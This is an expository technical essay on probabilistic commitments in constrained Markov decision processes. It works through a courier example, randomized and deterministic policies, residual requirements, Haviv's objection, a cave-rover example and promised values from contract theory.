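The courier maximizes 9x(B, own work) + 9x(C, own work). The second term is fixed at 0.9. The courier maximizes the first by delivering no more than it must, so x(B, deliver) = 0.8 and x(B, own work) = 0.1. The total is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8.

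To recover the policy, the agent divides the occupancy of each action by the total occupancy of its state:

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ_a′ x(s, a′).

At B this gives 0.8/0.9, so the courier delivers with probability 8/9. If the agent never reaches a state, the formula gives 0/0, and Teichteil-Königsbuch notes in *Path-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that any probabilities will do there. The choice affects neither the reward nor the commitment.

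This formula yields a policy that depends only on the current state, and an agent with a known model loses nothing by using one. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves this by taking any policy, even one that uses the whole history, and applying the formula to its occupancy measure to get a new policy. Both policies start in the same state. If they have the same probability of being in each state at one step, they have the same probability of taking each action there, and so the same probability of being in each state at the next step. The two policies therefore earn the same expected reward and reach Φ with the same probability.

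The same program can handle commitments about events along the way, provided that the state records whatever matters about the past. Teichteil-Königsbuch gives the example of a nuclear plant whose designers want at most a one-in-a-billion probability that a certain reactor fails while two others are still working. With a finite horizon, the modeller can add a marker to the state that shows whether this has happened, and limit the probability of ending with the marker set. The problem is harder over an infinite horizon because the occupancy measure usually discounts later events, while the designers' limit does not. Teichteil-Königsbuch handles this by solving a series of linear programs in which the discounting gradually disappears.

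### The price of a higher probability

For any ρ up to 0.9, solving the courier's program gives an expected reward of 9(1 − ρ). Committing to a probability 0.01 higher reduces that reward by 0.09, because the courier gives up 9 each time it delivers instead of doing its own work.

The expected reward lost per unit of ρ can change as ρ rises. The courier that sometimes finds work worth 20 expects 10.1 if it makes no commitment. As ρ rises from 0 to 0.8, it gives up its ordinary work first, losing 9 per unit of ρ, and its expected reward falls to 2.9. Beyond 0.8, it must also refuse some of the better offers, so the loss rises to 20 per unit of ρ, and at ρ = 0.9 the courier expects only 0.9.

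Zhang and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general. For a fixed deadline, the provider's value is a concave, piecewise linear function of the probability ρ, so each increase in ρ lowers the value by at least as much as an equal increase from a lower starting point.

The proof works by averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for ρ = 0.4 and ρ = 0.8. The result still satisfies the flow constraint, so it is the occupancy measure of some policy. That policy delivers with probability at least 0.6 and earns the average of the two rewards, so the best policy for ρ = 0.6 must earn at least as much.

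The proof depends on averaging the policies' occupancy measures rather than their action probabilities. Suppose two roads lead to the client. One courier always takes the northern road and delivers at the end of it, but would do its own work if it were at the end of the southern road. Another does the reverse. Both always deliver. A courier that averaged their action probabilities in each state would take each road half the time and, whichever it took, deliver only half the time. A courier with the average of their occupancy measures also takes each road half the time, but it always delivers.

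The straight segments also make the value easy to map. Zhang and colleagues compute the value at the two ends of a range of probabilities and at its midpoint. If the midpoint value equals the average of the end values, the function must be straight over the whole range because it is concave, and the search there can stop. Otherwise they split the range in half and repeat. This helps the two agents choose a commitment because, under the paper's assumptions, at least one commitment with the highest joint reward lies where two of the provider's segments meet or at one of the extreme probabilities.

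### Paying for delivery

The price can also replace the requirement to deliver with probability 0.8. Someone could pay the courier this price, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ, for each delivery and let it choose whether to deliver. The courier's problem then has no constraint, so Bellman's equation works again, with λ added to the reward for delivering.

If the courier also has to pay λρ in advance, its best total in the paid problem is at least its best reward under the commitment, because a policy that satisfies the commitment delivers with probability at least ρ and so recovers the advance on average. Every λ therefore gives an upper bound on what the committed courier can earn. With λ = 5, the courier prefers its own work and keeps 9 − 4 = 5. With λ = 15, it always delivers and keeps 0.9 + 13.5 − 12 = 2.4. The lowest bound comes at λ = 9, where the courier keeps 9 − 7.2 = 1.8,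 which is also the linear program's value. Altman shows in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that the lowest bound equals the constrained value under suitable conditions.

Chong and colleagues use the multiplier to state when a policy is optimal. They work with long-run average rewards, but the conditions have the same form for the courier:

- The policy satisfies the commitment.
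- The price is not negative.
- Either the price is 0 or the policy meets the commitment exactly.
- In every state that the policy reaches, it takes only actions that are best once the payments are included.

At λ = 9 the courier earns 9 at B whether it delivers or not, so the last condition allows every q from 0 to 1. Of these, only q = 8/9 meets the commitment exactly, as required. The courier never delivers if λ is lower and always delivers if λ is higher, so no value of λ makes 8/9 better for it than every other q.

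*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* warns that the right multiplier does not turn a constrained problem into an ordinary one. Ordinary planning methods can always return a deterministic policy, but neither deterministic policy solves the courier's problem. The post compares this to rock, paper, scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three at random with equal probability, every strategy does equally well on average, but a player who therefore always chooses rock can be exploited once the opponent notices.

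A modeller can add a bonus for keeping a commitment and then use a standard planner, but this works well only when the best policy is deterministic. In the courier example, a bonus slightly below 9 leaves the client with nothing, while a bonus slightly above 9 gives the client more than the courier promised and makes the courier give up 0.9 that it could have kept. If the courier sometimes finds work worth 20, however, any bonus between 9 and 20 makes it deliver on ordinary visits and take the better offers, which is the best policy for ρ = 0.8.

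### Why the courier has to randomize

Under the commitment, the courier's best policy is to deliver with probability 8/9 on each visit to B, which requires randomizing. If the courier may not randomize, it has to deliver every time, and its expected reward falls from 1.8 to 0.9. The difference is larger when the commitment is weaker. For ρ = 0.1, the expected reward is 8.1 with randomization but still 0.9 without it, because q = 1 is the only deterministic policy that ever delivers.

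Randomizing splits the visits to B into the required proportions. If something in the world already splits them, as the better offers do, the courier can use that instead of randomizing.

How often the courier should deliver at B also depends on how likely it was, when it set out, to get there. If the trip always led to B, a courier committed to ρ = 0.8 would need only q = 0.8. If the trip led to B with probability 0.85, the courier would need q = 16/17. A committed courier at B therefore has to know this probability, which an uncommitted courier could ignore.

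Tercan and Ozay (2025) study this problem in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, for processes that continue indefinitely with discounted rewards. An agent that found its best policy for one set of starting probabilities may have to solve for it again when they change. If the courier kept q = 8/9 when B became certain, it would deliver more often than it promised and earn 1.0 instead of 1.8. If it kept q = 8/9 when the probability of B dropped to 0.85, the client's chance of delivery would fall to about 0.76, below the promised 0.8.

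Tercan and Ozay avoid solving every new problem by reusing the multiplier and the state values from the original one. These give an upper bound on the best reward from any other starting probabilities, and computing it takes little more than a weighted average. If the agent's current policy still satisfies the commitment and its reward comes close to the bound, the agent doesn't need to plan again. In their numerical comparison, this bound was tighter than two alternatives. In the courier's case, the bound is exact. It is 1.8 no matter how likely B is, and the courier can earn 1.8 as long as it reaches B at least 80% of the time.

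### Several commitments at once

Each further commitment adds one inequality to the program. Suppose the courier carries parcels for two clients and has time at B to serve only one of them. It promises delivery to the first client with probability 0.5 and to the second with probability 0.3. The occupancies for serving them at B must be at least 0.5 and 0.3. Since the courier reaches B with probability 0.9, this leaves 0.1 for its own work. It serves the first client on five visits in nine, serves the second on three, and works for itself on one. Its expected reward is again 1.8. The courier could have kept a promise of 0.5 to either client, but not to both, because the two probabilities would add up to more than 0.9.

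The number of commitments limits how much the agent has to randomize. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves, for discounted problems, that if some policy satisfies all M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. In the finite-horizon program, this follows from the standard result that some optimal solution has no more non-zero variables than constraints, not counting non-negativity. There is one flow constraint for each state, and each state that the agent reaches needs at least one action, so each commitment allows at most one extra action. With a single commitment, the agent needs to randomize in at most one state, between two actions. The courier with two clients uses three actions at B, which is the limit for two commitments.

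Each commitment also has its own penalty weight, which is 0 for any commitment that the agent would more than satisfy anyway. In an example from Schmalz and Trevizan, a traveller wants to get from one place to another as cheaply as possible while using, on average, at most 5 units each of fuel and time.

| Speed | Money | Fuel | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Medium | 7 | 5 | 4 |
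| Fast | 5 | 9 | 2 |

The best policy is to go slowly with probability 0.6 and fast with probability 0.4. On average, it costs 2.6 and uses 4.2 units of fuel and all 5 units of time allowed. The traveller has fuel to spare, so the price of fuel is 0. Switching from slow to fast costs 4 more and saves 5 units of time, so the price of time is 0.8 per unit.

On any single trip, though, the traveller breaks one of the two limits, because a slow trip takes too long and a fast one burns too much fuel. The only deterministic policy that satisfies both limits is to go at medium speed, which costs 7. Whether the saving of 4.4 is worth having depends on what the limits are for. A traveller with a monthly fuel budget can reasonably go by averages, but if the tank holds 5 units, a limit on average fuel is the wrong constraint.

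### Policies without randomization

A deterministic policy can be worth insisting on even when averages are what matter. Schmalz and Trevizan mention that aviation rules may not permit random decisions, that such decisions raise ethical problems in medicine, and that agents find it harder to coordinate with a partner that randomizes. It is also hard to explain to a client that its parcel was not delivered because of a random number.

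The courier might try to meet such objections by making its random choice before it leaves. With probability 8/9 it adopts the policy of always delivering, and otherwise the policy of never delivering. Each policy is deterministic, and the occupancy measure is unchanged. Altman gives a linear program for finding the best such mixture. Choosing in advance helps if the problem is drawing random numbers on the road, but it is unlikely to satisfy a client who objects to chance deciding the matter.

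If the agent may not randomize, the permitted set of occupancy measures is no longer convex (it omits some points between its members), because the average of two deterministic policies' occupancy measures usually belongs to no deterministic policy. The proof that value is concave in ρ then fails. For example, the deterministic courier's value drops from 9 to 0.9 as soon as ρ exceeds 0, and stays there until ρ reaches 0.9.

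Finding the best policy also becomes much harder when the courier cannot randomize. Suppose chance sends the courier to one of thirty towns, and its own work pays a different amount in each. A courier that can randomize starts with the worst-paid town and adds towns in order of pay until its probability of delivering reaches ρ. It has to randomize only in the last town it adds, if at all, and the pay there is the price of the commitment. A courier that cannot randomize has to search more than a billion sets of towns for the one that gives up the least expected pay while having a total probability of at least ρ. This is a version of the knapsack problem, for which nobody knows a method that is both exact and fast in all cases.

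*Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* shows that the general discounted problem is NP-hard, so a fast exact method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that seem to have none. The proof uses the problem of finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. In the version in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, the points are states and the links between them are actions. The agent earns 1 each time it leaves a chosen point, and rewards lose value with delay. Two constraints fix the total at what the agent would earn by returning to the chosen point every N steps, where N is the number of points. A deterministic policy can achieve this only by visiting all the other points in between. A fast way to tell whether such a policy exists would therefore also solve the round-trip problem quickly.

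Dolgov and Durfee (2005), in *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, found a practical way to compute these policies by turning the linear program into a mixed-integer program, in which some variables can take only whole-number values. They add a variable Δ(s, a) for each state and action, which is 1 if the policy may take that action and 0 otherwise. The additional constraints are

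- Δ(s, a) is 0 or 1;
- Σ_a Δ(s, a) ≤ 1 for every state s;
- x(s, a) ≤ M Δ(s, a) for every state s and action a.

The sum allows at most one action in each state, and the last line forces the occupancy of every other action to 0. M is a constant large enough not to restrict the chosen action's occupancy. For the courier, either Δ(B, deliver) or Δ(B, own work) must be 0. The commitment rules out Δ(B, deliver) = 0, so the courier delivers on every visit to B and earns 0.9.

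In a finite-horizon process no occupancy exceeds 1, so M = 1 is enough, and Zhang and colleagues use that value in their 2016 paper. M is harder to choose in processes without a fixed end, where the agent may return to a state many times. Schmalz and Trevizan point out that if M is too small, the program may exclude the best policy or appear to have no solution at all. If M is very large, rounding errors can give a small occupancy to actions that should have none, and the resulting policy is not deterministic. They suggest using a feature of standard solvers that allows only one variable in a group to be non-zero, which makes M unnecessary.

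Mixed-integer programs can still take a very long time to solve. An agent that can accept a slightly worse policy can instead use the algorithm from *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024), which finds nearly optimal deterministic policies for a wide family of constraints. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the accuracy required.

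### Policies without memory

If the provider knows its decision process, it loses nothing by considering only policies without memory, because the occupancy formula turns any policy into an equally good one that uses only the current state. But the restriction can be harmful when the provider is unsure which of several processes is the true one, because a policy without memory ignores past evidence about this.

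An agent may still ignore that evidence to make the computation much smaller. Zhang and colleagues formulate the problem of finding the best memoryless policy in this case. Each candidate process needs its own occupancy measure, because the same policy reaches states with different probabilities in each process. But the agent does not know which process it is in, so in any given state all the occupancy measures must give the same action probabilities. This requires extra constraints that set ratios of variables equal to one another, and a linear program cannot contain such constraints.

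The permitted set is again not convex. Suppose an agent chooses at random between two memoryless policies before it starts. In a single known process, some memoryless policy has the same occupancy measure as this mixture. With two candidate processes, the formula may give one memoryless policy for the first process and a different one for the second. The agent would then have to remember which policy it drew to reproduce the mixture in both processes.

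## What a commitment still requires after events have unfolded

A courier promises delivery with probability at least 0.8, as calculated before it sets out. By time 1 it has reached either B or C, and it may have learned something that makes it want to change its plan. The promise covers only the probability at the start, so the courier has to work out the residual requirement, which is what a plan beginning at B or C must satisfy to keep the promise.

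### The courier at B and at C

The courier might apply the original threshold again and accept any new plan that delivers the parcel with probability at least 0.8 from wherever the courier is now. At C no plan can do this, because the courier cannot deliver from there. Zhang and colleagues, in the 2020 paper that defines the triple (Φ, T, ρ), show that bad luck can put an agent in this position even when it follows a policy from the committed set.

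At B, the original probability is too low a requirement. A courier that delivers on 80% of its visits to B meets it, but the courier reaches B only nine times in ten, so the client's chance of delivery from the start is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Zhang and colleagues overlook this half of the problem. They remark that an agent certainly respects its commitment if it switches to a plan that achieves the original probability from its current state, but the courier at B is a counterexample. Their method does not depend on the remark.

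The courier has to work out the two requirements together. If it owes the client a probability r_B of delivery at B and r_C at C, the promise needs

0.9 r_B + 0.1 r_C ≥ 0.8.

Since r_C can only be 0, r_B must be at least 8/9. The courier has no remaining obligation at C and may do its own work there. At B it must do more than the 0.8 it promised, because its deliveries from B have to make up for the trips that end at C.

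### Matching the old plan

The courier's requirements follow from the promise alone only because it cannot deliver from C. Suppose instead that the trip leads to an eastern or a western town with equal probability, that the courier can deliver from either, and that it has promised delivery with probability 0.5. It could always deliver from the east and never from the west, do the reverse, or deliver half the time from each. All three plans keep the promise, but once the courier arrives in the east, they require it to deliver with probability 1, 0 and 0.5 respectively. The triple (Φ, T, ρ) does not determine which requirement is right.

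The rule that Zhang and colleagues adopt takes the answer from the plan the provider has been following. If the provider is in state s_t at time t and its old plan is π, the residual requirement is

ρ_t = Pr(S_T ∈ Φ | S_t = s_t; π).

After events have unfolded, the commitment still requires a probability of success at least as high as the old plan would give from the state the provider has reached. The provider may adopt any new plan that meets this requirement. Once time T has passed, the commitment requires nothing more.

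The provider can always satisfy this requirement by continuing with the old plan. The rule also protects the recipient by keeping the chance of success, judged from the start, at or above ρ. Under the old plan, that chance is the average of the chances from each state the provider might be in at time t, weighted by how likely the provider is to be in that state. A revision cannot change those weights, which depend on what the provider has already done, and the rule prevents it from lowering any of the chances, so the average cannot fall. If the provider revises its plan again later, it compares the new plan with the one it is then following, so the guarantee holds for any number of revisions.

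A provider that is unsure which decision process it faces evaluates the old plan using its current beliefs. Suppose the courier allowed for a possible bridge closure when it made its promise and now learns that the bridge is probably closed. Its old plan is now less likely to succeed, so the commitment requires less of the courier. News that the bridge is open would raise the requirement. News about pay usually doesn't affect the requirement, because pay doesn't change the chance that a given plan delivers the parcel.

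The exception is a plan that already provided for the news. One example is the courier whose own work at B is worth 20 on one visit in nine. If it planned for these offers, it planned never to deliver when an offer comes and always to deliver otherwise, so it owes delivery with probability 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. If it knew nothing of the offers and planned to choose at random, it owes delivery with probability 8/9 whether or not an offer comes, so it must usually refuse the offer. It can't justify accepting by proposing to deliver on all visits without offers, because those visits aren't part of this trip and nothing obliges it to use them to make up for this one. This seems harsh, since the client would lose nothing if the courier took every such offer and delivered on all other visits.

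The courier's own random choice must also count as an event. If the courier at B draws "deliver" and then draws again hoping for a different answer, it will deliver on fewer than eight visits in nine. Under the old plan, the courier would certainly deliver after the first draw, so the residual requirement is to deliver with probability 1.

### The flaw in the 2016 rule

In 2016, Zhang and colleagues used a looser test. A provider could change its plan if the policy combining its conduct so far with the new plan reached Φ with probability at least ρ, evaluated from the initial state. Among the policies that passed, the provider chose the one that was best for itself from its current state. This test looks like the definition of a probabilistic commitment. Zhang and colleagues withdrew it in 2020, explaining in a footnote, only in general terms, that a dishonest provider could sometimes exploit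 it to increase its own reward.

In a hypothetical example, the courier again reaches the eastern or the western town with equal probability and has promised to deliver with probability 0.5. Its own work in each town pays 10 with probability 0.8 and 5 with probability 0.2, independently of the other town, and it learns a town's pay only when it arrives. Delivering earns it nothing. Before leaving, it plans to deliver half the time from whichever town it reaches.

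The courier arrives in the east, learns the pay there, and so plans again. It chooses the policy "do my own work in the east, always deliver from the west". Judged from the start, this policy delivers with probability 0.5, so it passes the test. But the courier is already in the east, so it never has to deliver. If the trip had led to the west, it would have chosen to deliver only from the east. The client therefore never receives a parcel, even though every policy the courier adopts would have kept the promise if the courier had followed it from the start.

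The 2016 proof that the method respects commitments fails here. Zhang and colleagues noted that each policy the provider might end up with succeeds with probability at least ρ, and they averaged over those policies. But which policy the provider ends up with depends on where it has gone. "Always deliver from the west" succeeds on half of all trips, but the courier adopts it only on trips to the east, where it always fails.

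The linear program printed in the 2016 paper is harder to exploit than the rule it is meant to implement, because it adds up the rewards in every state the provider might have been in at that time. The courier then moves its duty to the other town only if work in the town it has reached pays more than the average of 9 it expects in the other. It does its own work when it finds pay of 10 and delivers when it finds pay of 5. The client's chance of a delivery is therefore 0.2, which is above zero but far below 0.5.

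*Time consistency and moving horizons in risk measures* (Cohen and Elliott, 2018), a paper about investors who keep revising their plans, contains a definition that helps to identify what was missing. The definition applies to the set of policies that agree with everything an agent has done so far, including what it would have done had events gone differently. This set has the pasting property if the agent can take any two policies from it, follow one if some event has happened and the other if it has not, and still be following a policy in the set. The courier's committed set lacks this property. It contains "work in the east, deliver from the west" and "deliver from the east, work in the west", but not "work in the east, work in the west", which combines the eastern half of the first with the western half of the second and never delivers.

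The 2020 rule sets a separate requirement for each town. If the courier planned to deliver half the time from each, every acceptable revision must deliver at least half the time from each. Any combination of acceptable revisions meets both requirements too, so the courier can decide what to do in one town without considering what it would have done in the other.

### Haviv's objection

The residual requirement still makes the courier's duty at B depend on C, where it is not and, on this trip, never will be. In 1996 Haviv published an example intended to show that this kind of dependence is a defect in constrained decision problems. Chong and colleagues restate it. The agent wants the highest average reward over the long run, subject to a limit on how much of its time it spends in certain bad states. From the start the process moves with equal probability to one of two places:

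- a part of the process that pays nothing, where the agent has no choices and spends 0.2 of its time in bad states;
- a state y, where the agent chooses between action a, which leads to $10 per step, and action b, which leads to $20 per step but puts it in bad states 0.1 of the time.

The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 0.125. If the agent plans to choose b at y, the expected share from the start is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, which exceeds the limit. So it must choose a at y, which leads to bad states less often. But an agent that started at y with the same limit would choose b, because 0.1 is below 0.125 and b gives twice the reward. The policy that is best from the start is not best from y, so the example seems to violate Bellman's principle of optimality.

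Chong and colleagues reply that the agent at y faces a different problem from an agent that starts there. The unlucky half of the process accounts for 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of the permitted 0.125. That leaves 0.025 for a state that the agent reaches half the time, so the limit at y is 0.025/0.5 = 0.05. Action b exceeds this limit, and a is the best action that satisfies it. In general,

limit at y = (original limit − contribution of the other states) / probability of reaching y.

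The courier's requirement at B has the same form: (0.8 − 0.1 × 0)/0.9 = 8/9. With the limit adjusted this way, the rest of an optimal policy is optimal for the remaining problem, so a version of Bellman's principle still holds.

They doubt that this would satisfy Haviv. The agent at y knows it has avoided the unlucky half, yet it must give up $10 per step because of bad states it will never visit. They quote Shapiro's definition of time consistency, under which an agent's decisions should not depend on scenarios it already knows cannot happen. Choosing a at y violates this condition.

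### Squander or save

The dependence can also make a limit far too lax. In a second example from Chong and colleagues, "squander or save", someone has a small chance of winning a lottery and wants to limit the expected share of time spent broke to 0.3. A loser chooses whether to buy a yacht, and a winner chooses whether to squander all the money. Buying the yacht leaves a loser broke 0.4 of the time, compared with 0.2 otherwise.

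Suppose the chance of winning is one in a hundred. Losers who do without the yacht contribute 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198 to the expected share, which leaves 0.102 under the limit. A winner who squandered everything and stayed broke forever would add only 0.01. The limit permits squandering because winning is so unlikely that whatever the winner does hardly affects the average, not because the winner is rich. Since squandering is more enjoyable, the best policy from the start includes it.

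A probabilistic commitment has the same gap. If the courier passes the client's door on one trip in a hundred, it can usually keep its promise without delivering on any of those trips, even if delivery would be easy.

Haviv's own remedy was to require the agent to respect the limit on every possible path instead of on average. This works well in the lottery example, where a winner may no longer squander the money. In a variant where winners and losers both decide whether to buy a yacht, it sensibly lets only winners buy one. But in Haviv's original example, the agent has no acceptable policy, because half the time the process enters the part where the agent spends 0.2 of its time in bad states, and no action can prevent this. A courier that had to deliver on every path could make no promise either, because some trips end at C.

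Chong and colleagues conclude that a limit should apply only to the consequences of the agent's decisions. In Haviv's example, this means limiting the time in bad states after a or b and ignoring the unlucky half, which the agent cannot avoid. The agent then chooses b at y, whether or not it started there.

Their proposal resembles the argument that an agent can commit only to what it controls. It is persuasive if the limit expresses the agent's own caution, because an agent at y has no reason to be extra careful because of troubles it has escaped. The proposal is less persuasive if somebody else relies on the average. An insurer that covers many such agents and has set its premiums for an expected share of 0.125 faces a share of 0.15 once they all choose b. The client who planned around a 0.8 chance of delivery is in the same position. The client could ask for a commitment that mentions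 only the courier's conduct at B, but someone must still take C into account to know that the right number there is 8/9 and not 0.8.

### The rover in the cave

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) objects to limits judged only from the start because of what they allow a machine to do after bad news. In its example, a rover must drive through one of two tunnels in a cave. Tunnel A promises more reward but has an even chance of being rocky, and driving over rocks does 10 units of wheel damage. The rover's expected damage must not exceed 5. Its sensor identifies the terrain correctly with probability 0.8.

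If the sensor indicates rocks in tunnel A, the chance that the tunnel is rocky rises to 0.8 and the expected damage to 8. If it indicates clear ground, the expected damage falls to 2. The two readings are equally likely, so a rover that drives through A regardless has expected damage of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, which is within the limit. In a simplified version of the problem, this policy earns 12, while choosing tunnel B at the outset earns 10 with the same expected damage. The best policy from the start is therefore to drive into A whatever the sensor indicates. Half the time, the rover accepts expected damage of 8 although it could still take a less damaging route. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction".

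Planning again after the reading does not solve the problem. No damage has occurred yet, so the rover still has its whole allowance of 5. After a reading of rocks it rules out tunnel A, where it expects 8, and turns to B. But it has already given up the better reward it could have had by choosing B at the outset. Ho and colleagues simulated the rover with three ways of planning:

| How the rover plans | Average reward | Average cost |
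|---|---|---|
| Makes a plan at the start and keeps to it | 12.00 | 5.19 |
| Plans again at each step with what remains of the limit | 6.12 | 3.25 |
| Plans from the start to respect the limit at every later belief | 10.00 | 5.00 |

The exact expected cost of the first policy is 5, and the extra 0.19 is sampling error. The rover that replans does worst because it chose its first action expecting to enter A after either reading, and then did not. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, it would instead carry forward a limit of 8 after reading rocks and 2 after reading clear ground. It would then keep its original plan and earn 12. This avoids the loss from inconsistent planning, but the rover still drives towards the rocks.

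The third row is their own proposal. At every belief the rover might hold, the expected damage so far plus the expected damage still to come must stay within the original limit. The rover can track its remaining allowance by subtracting the expected damage of each action as it takes it (and adjusting for discounting, if later damage counts for less). Low expected damage after good news can no longer offset high expected damage after bad news. The rover may still suffer more damage than the limit, because a tunnel that is probably clear may turn out to be rocky, but it must not take an action whose expected damage, given what it knows, exceeds the allowance. This makes the proposal less strict than Haviv's, which requires damage to stay within the limit on every path.

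Ho and colleagues prove that the additional limits remove the need to randomize. The limits apply separately to what follows each action, so if an acceptable policy chooses at random between two actions, each is acceptable on its own, and the agent can always take the better one. The limits also restore Bellman's principle if the state includes the remaining allowance, which makes ordinary backward planning possible.

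Enforcing the later limits as well as the one at the start reduces reward by widely varying amounts. A planner that does this was compared on six test problems with a standard one, which respects the limit only from the start. On one problem, in which a rover collects rock samples, the reward fell from 11.98 to 11.77. On a smaller version of the same problem, it fell from 10.43 to 6.52. The limits may not explain the whole difference, because the planner that enforces them does not always find the best policy. The standard planner broke the later limits in 36% to 75% of its runs. It had to respect only the limit at the start, so these violations show how often the two rules disagree rather than how often the planner failed.

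The proposal suits the rover much better than the courier. The rover can usually avoid damage by taking another route, so it can meet a limit on expected damage after every reading. The courier cannot avoid C. If its chance of failure had to stay at or below 0.2 in every state it might reach, it could not promise delivery with probability 0.8, and the same problem arises for any promised probability above 0. Limits at every later belief therefore work for promises to avoid harm when a safe action is always available, but they rule out most promises to achieve something that depends on luck.

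The number of times the agent will act also matters. A company with a thousand rovers and a fixed budget for wheels may reasonably care only about average damage, and it gains 2 per rover by sending them all into A. A space agency with one rover has more reason to ask what that rover should do given the reading it actually has.

Some limits judged from the start produce worse behaviour than the rover's. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) describes an agent that tries to keep its costs low but must also keep the variance of its total cost small. Its first cost is 0 or 10 with equal probability, and its second is at least 10. If the second cost is always 10, the total is 10 or 20, with a variance of 25. If the variance must be lower than this, the agent deliberately incurs a second cost of 20 whenever the first was 0, so that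 the total is always 20 and the variance is 0. A limit on an expected total, such as the rover's, never gives the agent a reason to add needless cost, because extra damage only uses up the allowance. A probabilistic commitment doesn't either, since failing to deliver when delivery would add no cost can only make the promise harder to keep.

### Promised values

Economists met the same difficulty in the theory of long-term contracts. An employer who cannot observe how hard a worker tries may want to reward good results with higher pay later. The best contract may then base today's pay on the worker's whole history in the job, and the number of possible histories soon becomes unmanageable. Spear and Srivastava (1987), in *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting*, showed that the employer can replace the history with one number, the expected discounted utility that the contract still promises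 the worker. Two workers with different histories but the same promised utility can have the same contract terms from then on.

Golosov, Tsyvinski and Werquin (2016), in *Recursive Contracts and Endogenously Incomplete Markets*, survey the many uses of this device, from social insurance to lending between countries. Their main example is a planner who insures people against changes in their needs, which only they can observe. Someone who reports a need θ receives consumption c(θ) now and a promise w(θ) of utility from the next period on. If the planner has already promised the person v, and the reports are independent from one period to the next, the new promises must satisfy

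v = Σ π(θ) [ θ U(c(θ)) + β w(θ) ],

where π(θ) is the probability of need θ, U is the utility of consumption and β is the discount factor. The planner may promise more after some reports and less after others, but on average it must deliver v. By giving people who report great need more now and a smaller promise for later, it can discourage those with little need from making the same claim.

A residual requirement is a promised value in which the thing promised is a probability of success. The courier can therefore plan backward after all, if it keeps track of how much it still owes as well as where it is. Let V(s, r) be the most it can earn from state s while still delivering with probability at least r. At B it delivers with probability r and does its own work otherwise, so V(B, r) = 9(1 − r). At C, V(C, 0) = 9, and no higher requirement is possible. At the start the courier chooses the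 requirements r_B and r_C that it will carry forward, to maximize

0.9 V(B, r_B) + 0.1 V(C, r_C), subject to 0.9 r_B + 0.1 r_C ≥ 0.8.

The solution is r_B = 8/9 and r_C = 0, and the expected reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8, as in the linear program. Bellman's equation failed for the committed courier because the state left out what the commitment still required. Adding this requirement makes the problem harder to solve, because the agent must now find the best action for every combination of a state and a requirement, and the requirement can take any value from 0 to 1.

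Chow and Pavone use this method for limits on risk. At each step their agent chooses an action and the risk allowance it will have in each possible next state. Their formula for updating the allowance differs slightly from the rule of Zhang and colleagues when a plan does better than required. Suppose a courier has promised to deliver with probability 0.8 but plans to deliver on every visit to B, which gives the client 0.9. Under the rule of Zhang and colleagues, a courier that reaches B must still deliver every time, as planned. Under the formula, adapted to a minimum probability, it keeps its margin of 0.1 and must deliver from B with probability 0.9. From the start, that gives the client 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which still meets the promise. The rule of Zhang and colleagues is stricter because it obliges the courier to provide the extra probability in its first plan, which benefits only the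 client, who was never promised it.

The insurance planner and the courier differ in who knows about the promise. In the contracts that economists study, the future promise is part of the deal and people respond to it today, so an employer who quietly reduced it would remove the worker's reason to make an effort. The courier's client knows only the 0.8 and never learns whether the courier owes 8/9 or nothing. The courier can therefore distribute its requirements among the possible states however it likes, as long as it does so before it finds out which one it will reach.

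An agent can also carry forward a Lagrange multiplier instead of a quantity. *Recursive Contracts* (Marcet and Marimon, 2019) studies a wide class of problems in which promises about the future constrain present decisions, and the solution therefore does not satisfy Bellman's equation. The paper recovers a similar equation by adding a variable that summarizes past commitments through their multipliers. The planner then weights the interests of those it made promises to according to this variable. The courier would need to remember the probability it still owes as well as its multiplier, because at a multiplier of 9 it is indifferent between delivering and doing its own work.

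## Planning when the agent expects to learn

A provider often makes a commitment before it knows what keeping it will cost. Durfee and Singh work this out for their robot with the perfectly reliable switch, which opens a gate for a human user. There is an even chance that a crowd has made the area around the switch unpleasant for the robot. The robot finds out after its first step, when the cell it enters pays −1 if there is no crowd and −1.01 if there is one. It can then go on to the switch or turn aside to a safe cell. Its total rewards are:

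| | Go to the switch | Go to the safe cell |
|---|---|---|
| No crowd | 1.01 | −0.79 |
| Crowd | −5.01 | −0.81 |

If the robot settles its route before it sets out, its expected value is −2 for going to the switch and −0.8 for going to the safe cell. (Durfee and Singh print −3 for the switch, but 1.01 and −5.01 average −2.) Suppose it has promised to open the gate with probability 0.5. If it keeps this promise by tossing a coin before it leaves, its expected value is −1.4. If it may follow any policy in the committed set, it can choose to go to the switch only when there is no crowd. The gate still opens half the time, but the expected value rises to 0.10.

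The user gains 3 when the gate opens, so the robot and the user together expect 1.6 under this arrangement. If the robot promises to open the gate with certainty, they expect only 1.0, because the robot must then go through the crowd and loses more by doing so than the user gains.

A robot with unlimited computing power could work out its response to every observation before leaving, and it would never want to change that plan. Most agents cannot plan so thoroughly and must work out some of their responses later. A committed set gives them the latitude to do so, as long as they respect the residual requirement.

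### The belief state

A provider that faces several candidate processes can see its current state and rewards but not which process it is in. Its belief state is a pair b = (s, μ), where s is the current state and μ gives the current probability of each candidate. After the provider takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in s′, the new probability of candidate k is proportional to

μ(k) × P_k(s′ | s, a) × [1 if R_k(s, a) = r, and 0 otherwise].

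Candidates that made the observation likely gain probability, and candidates that ruled it out drop to zero.

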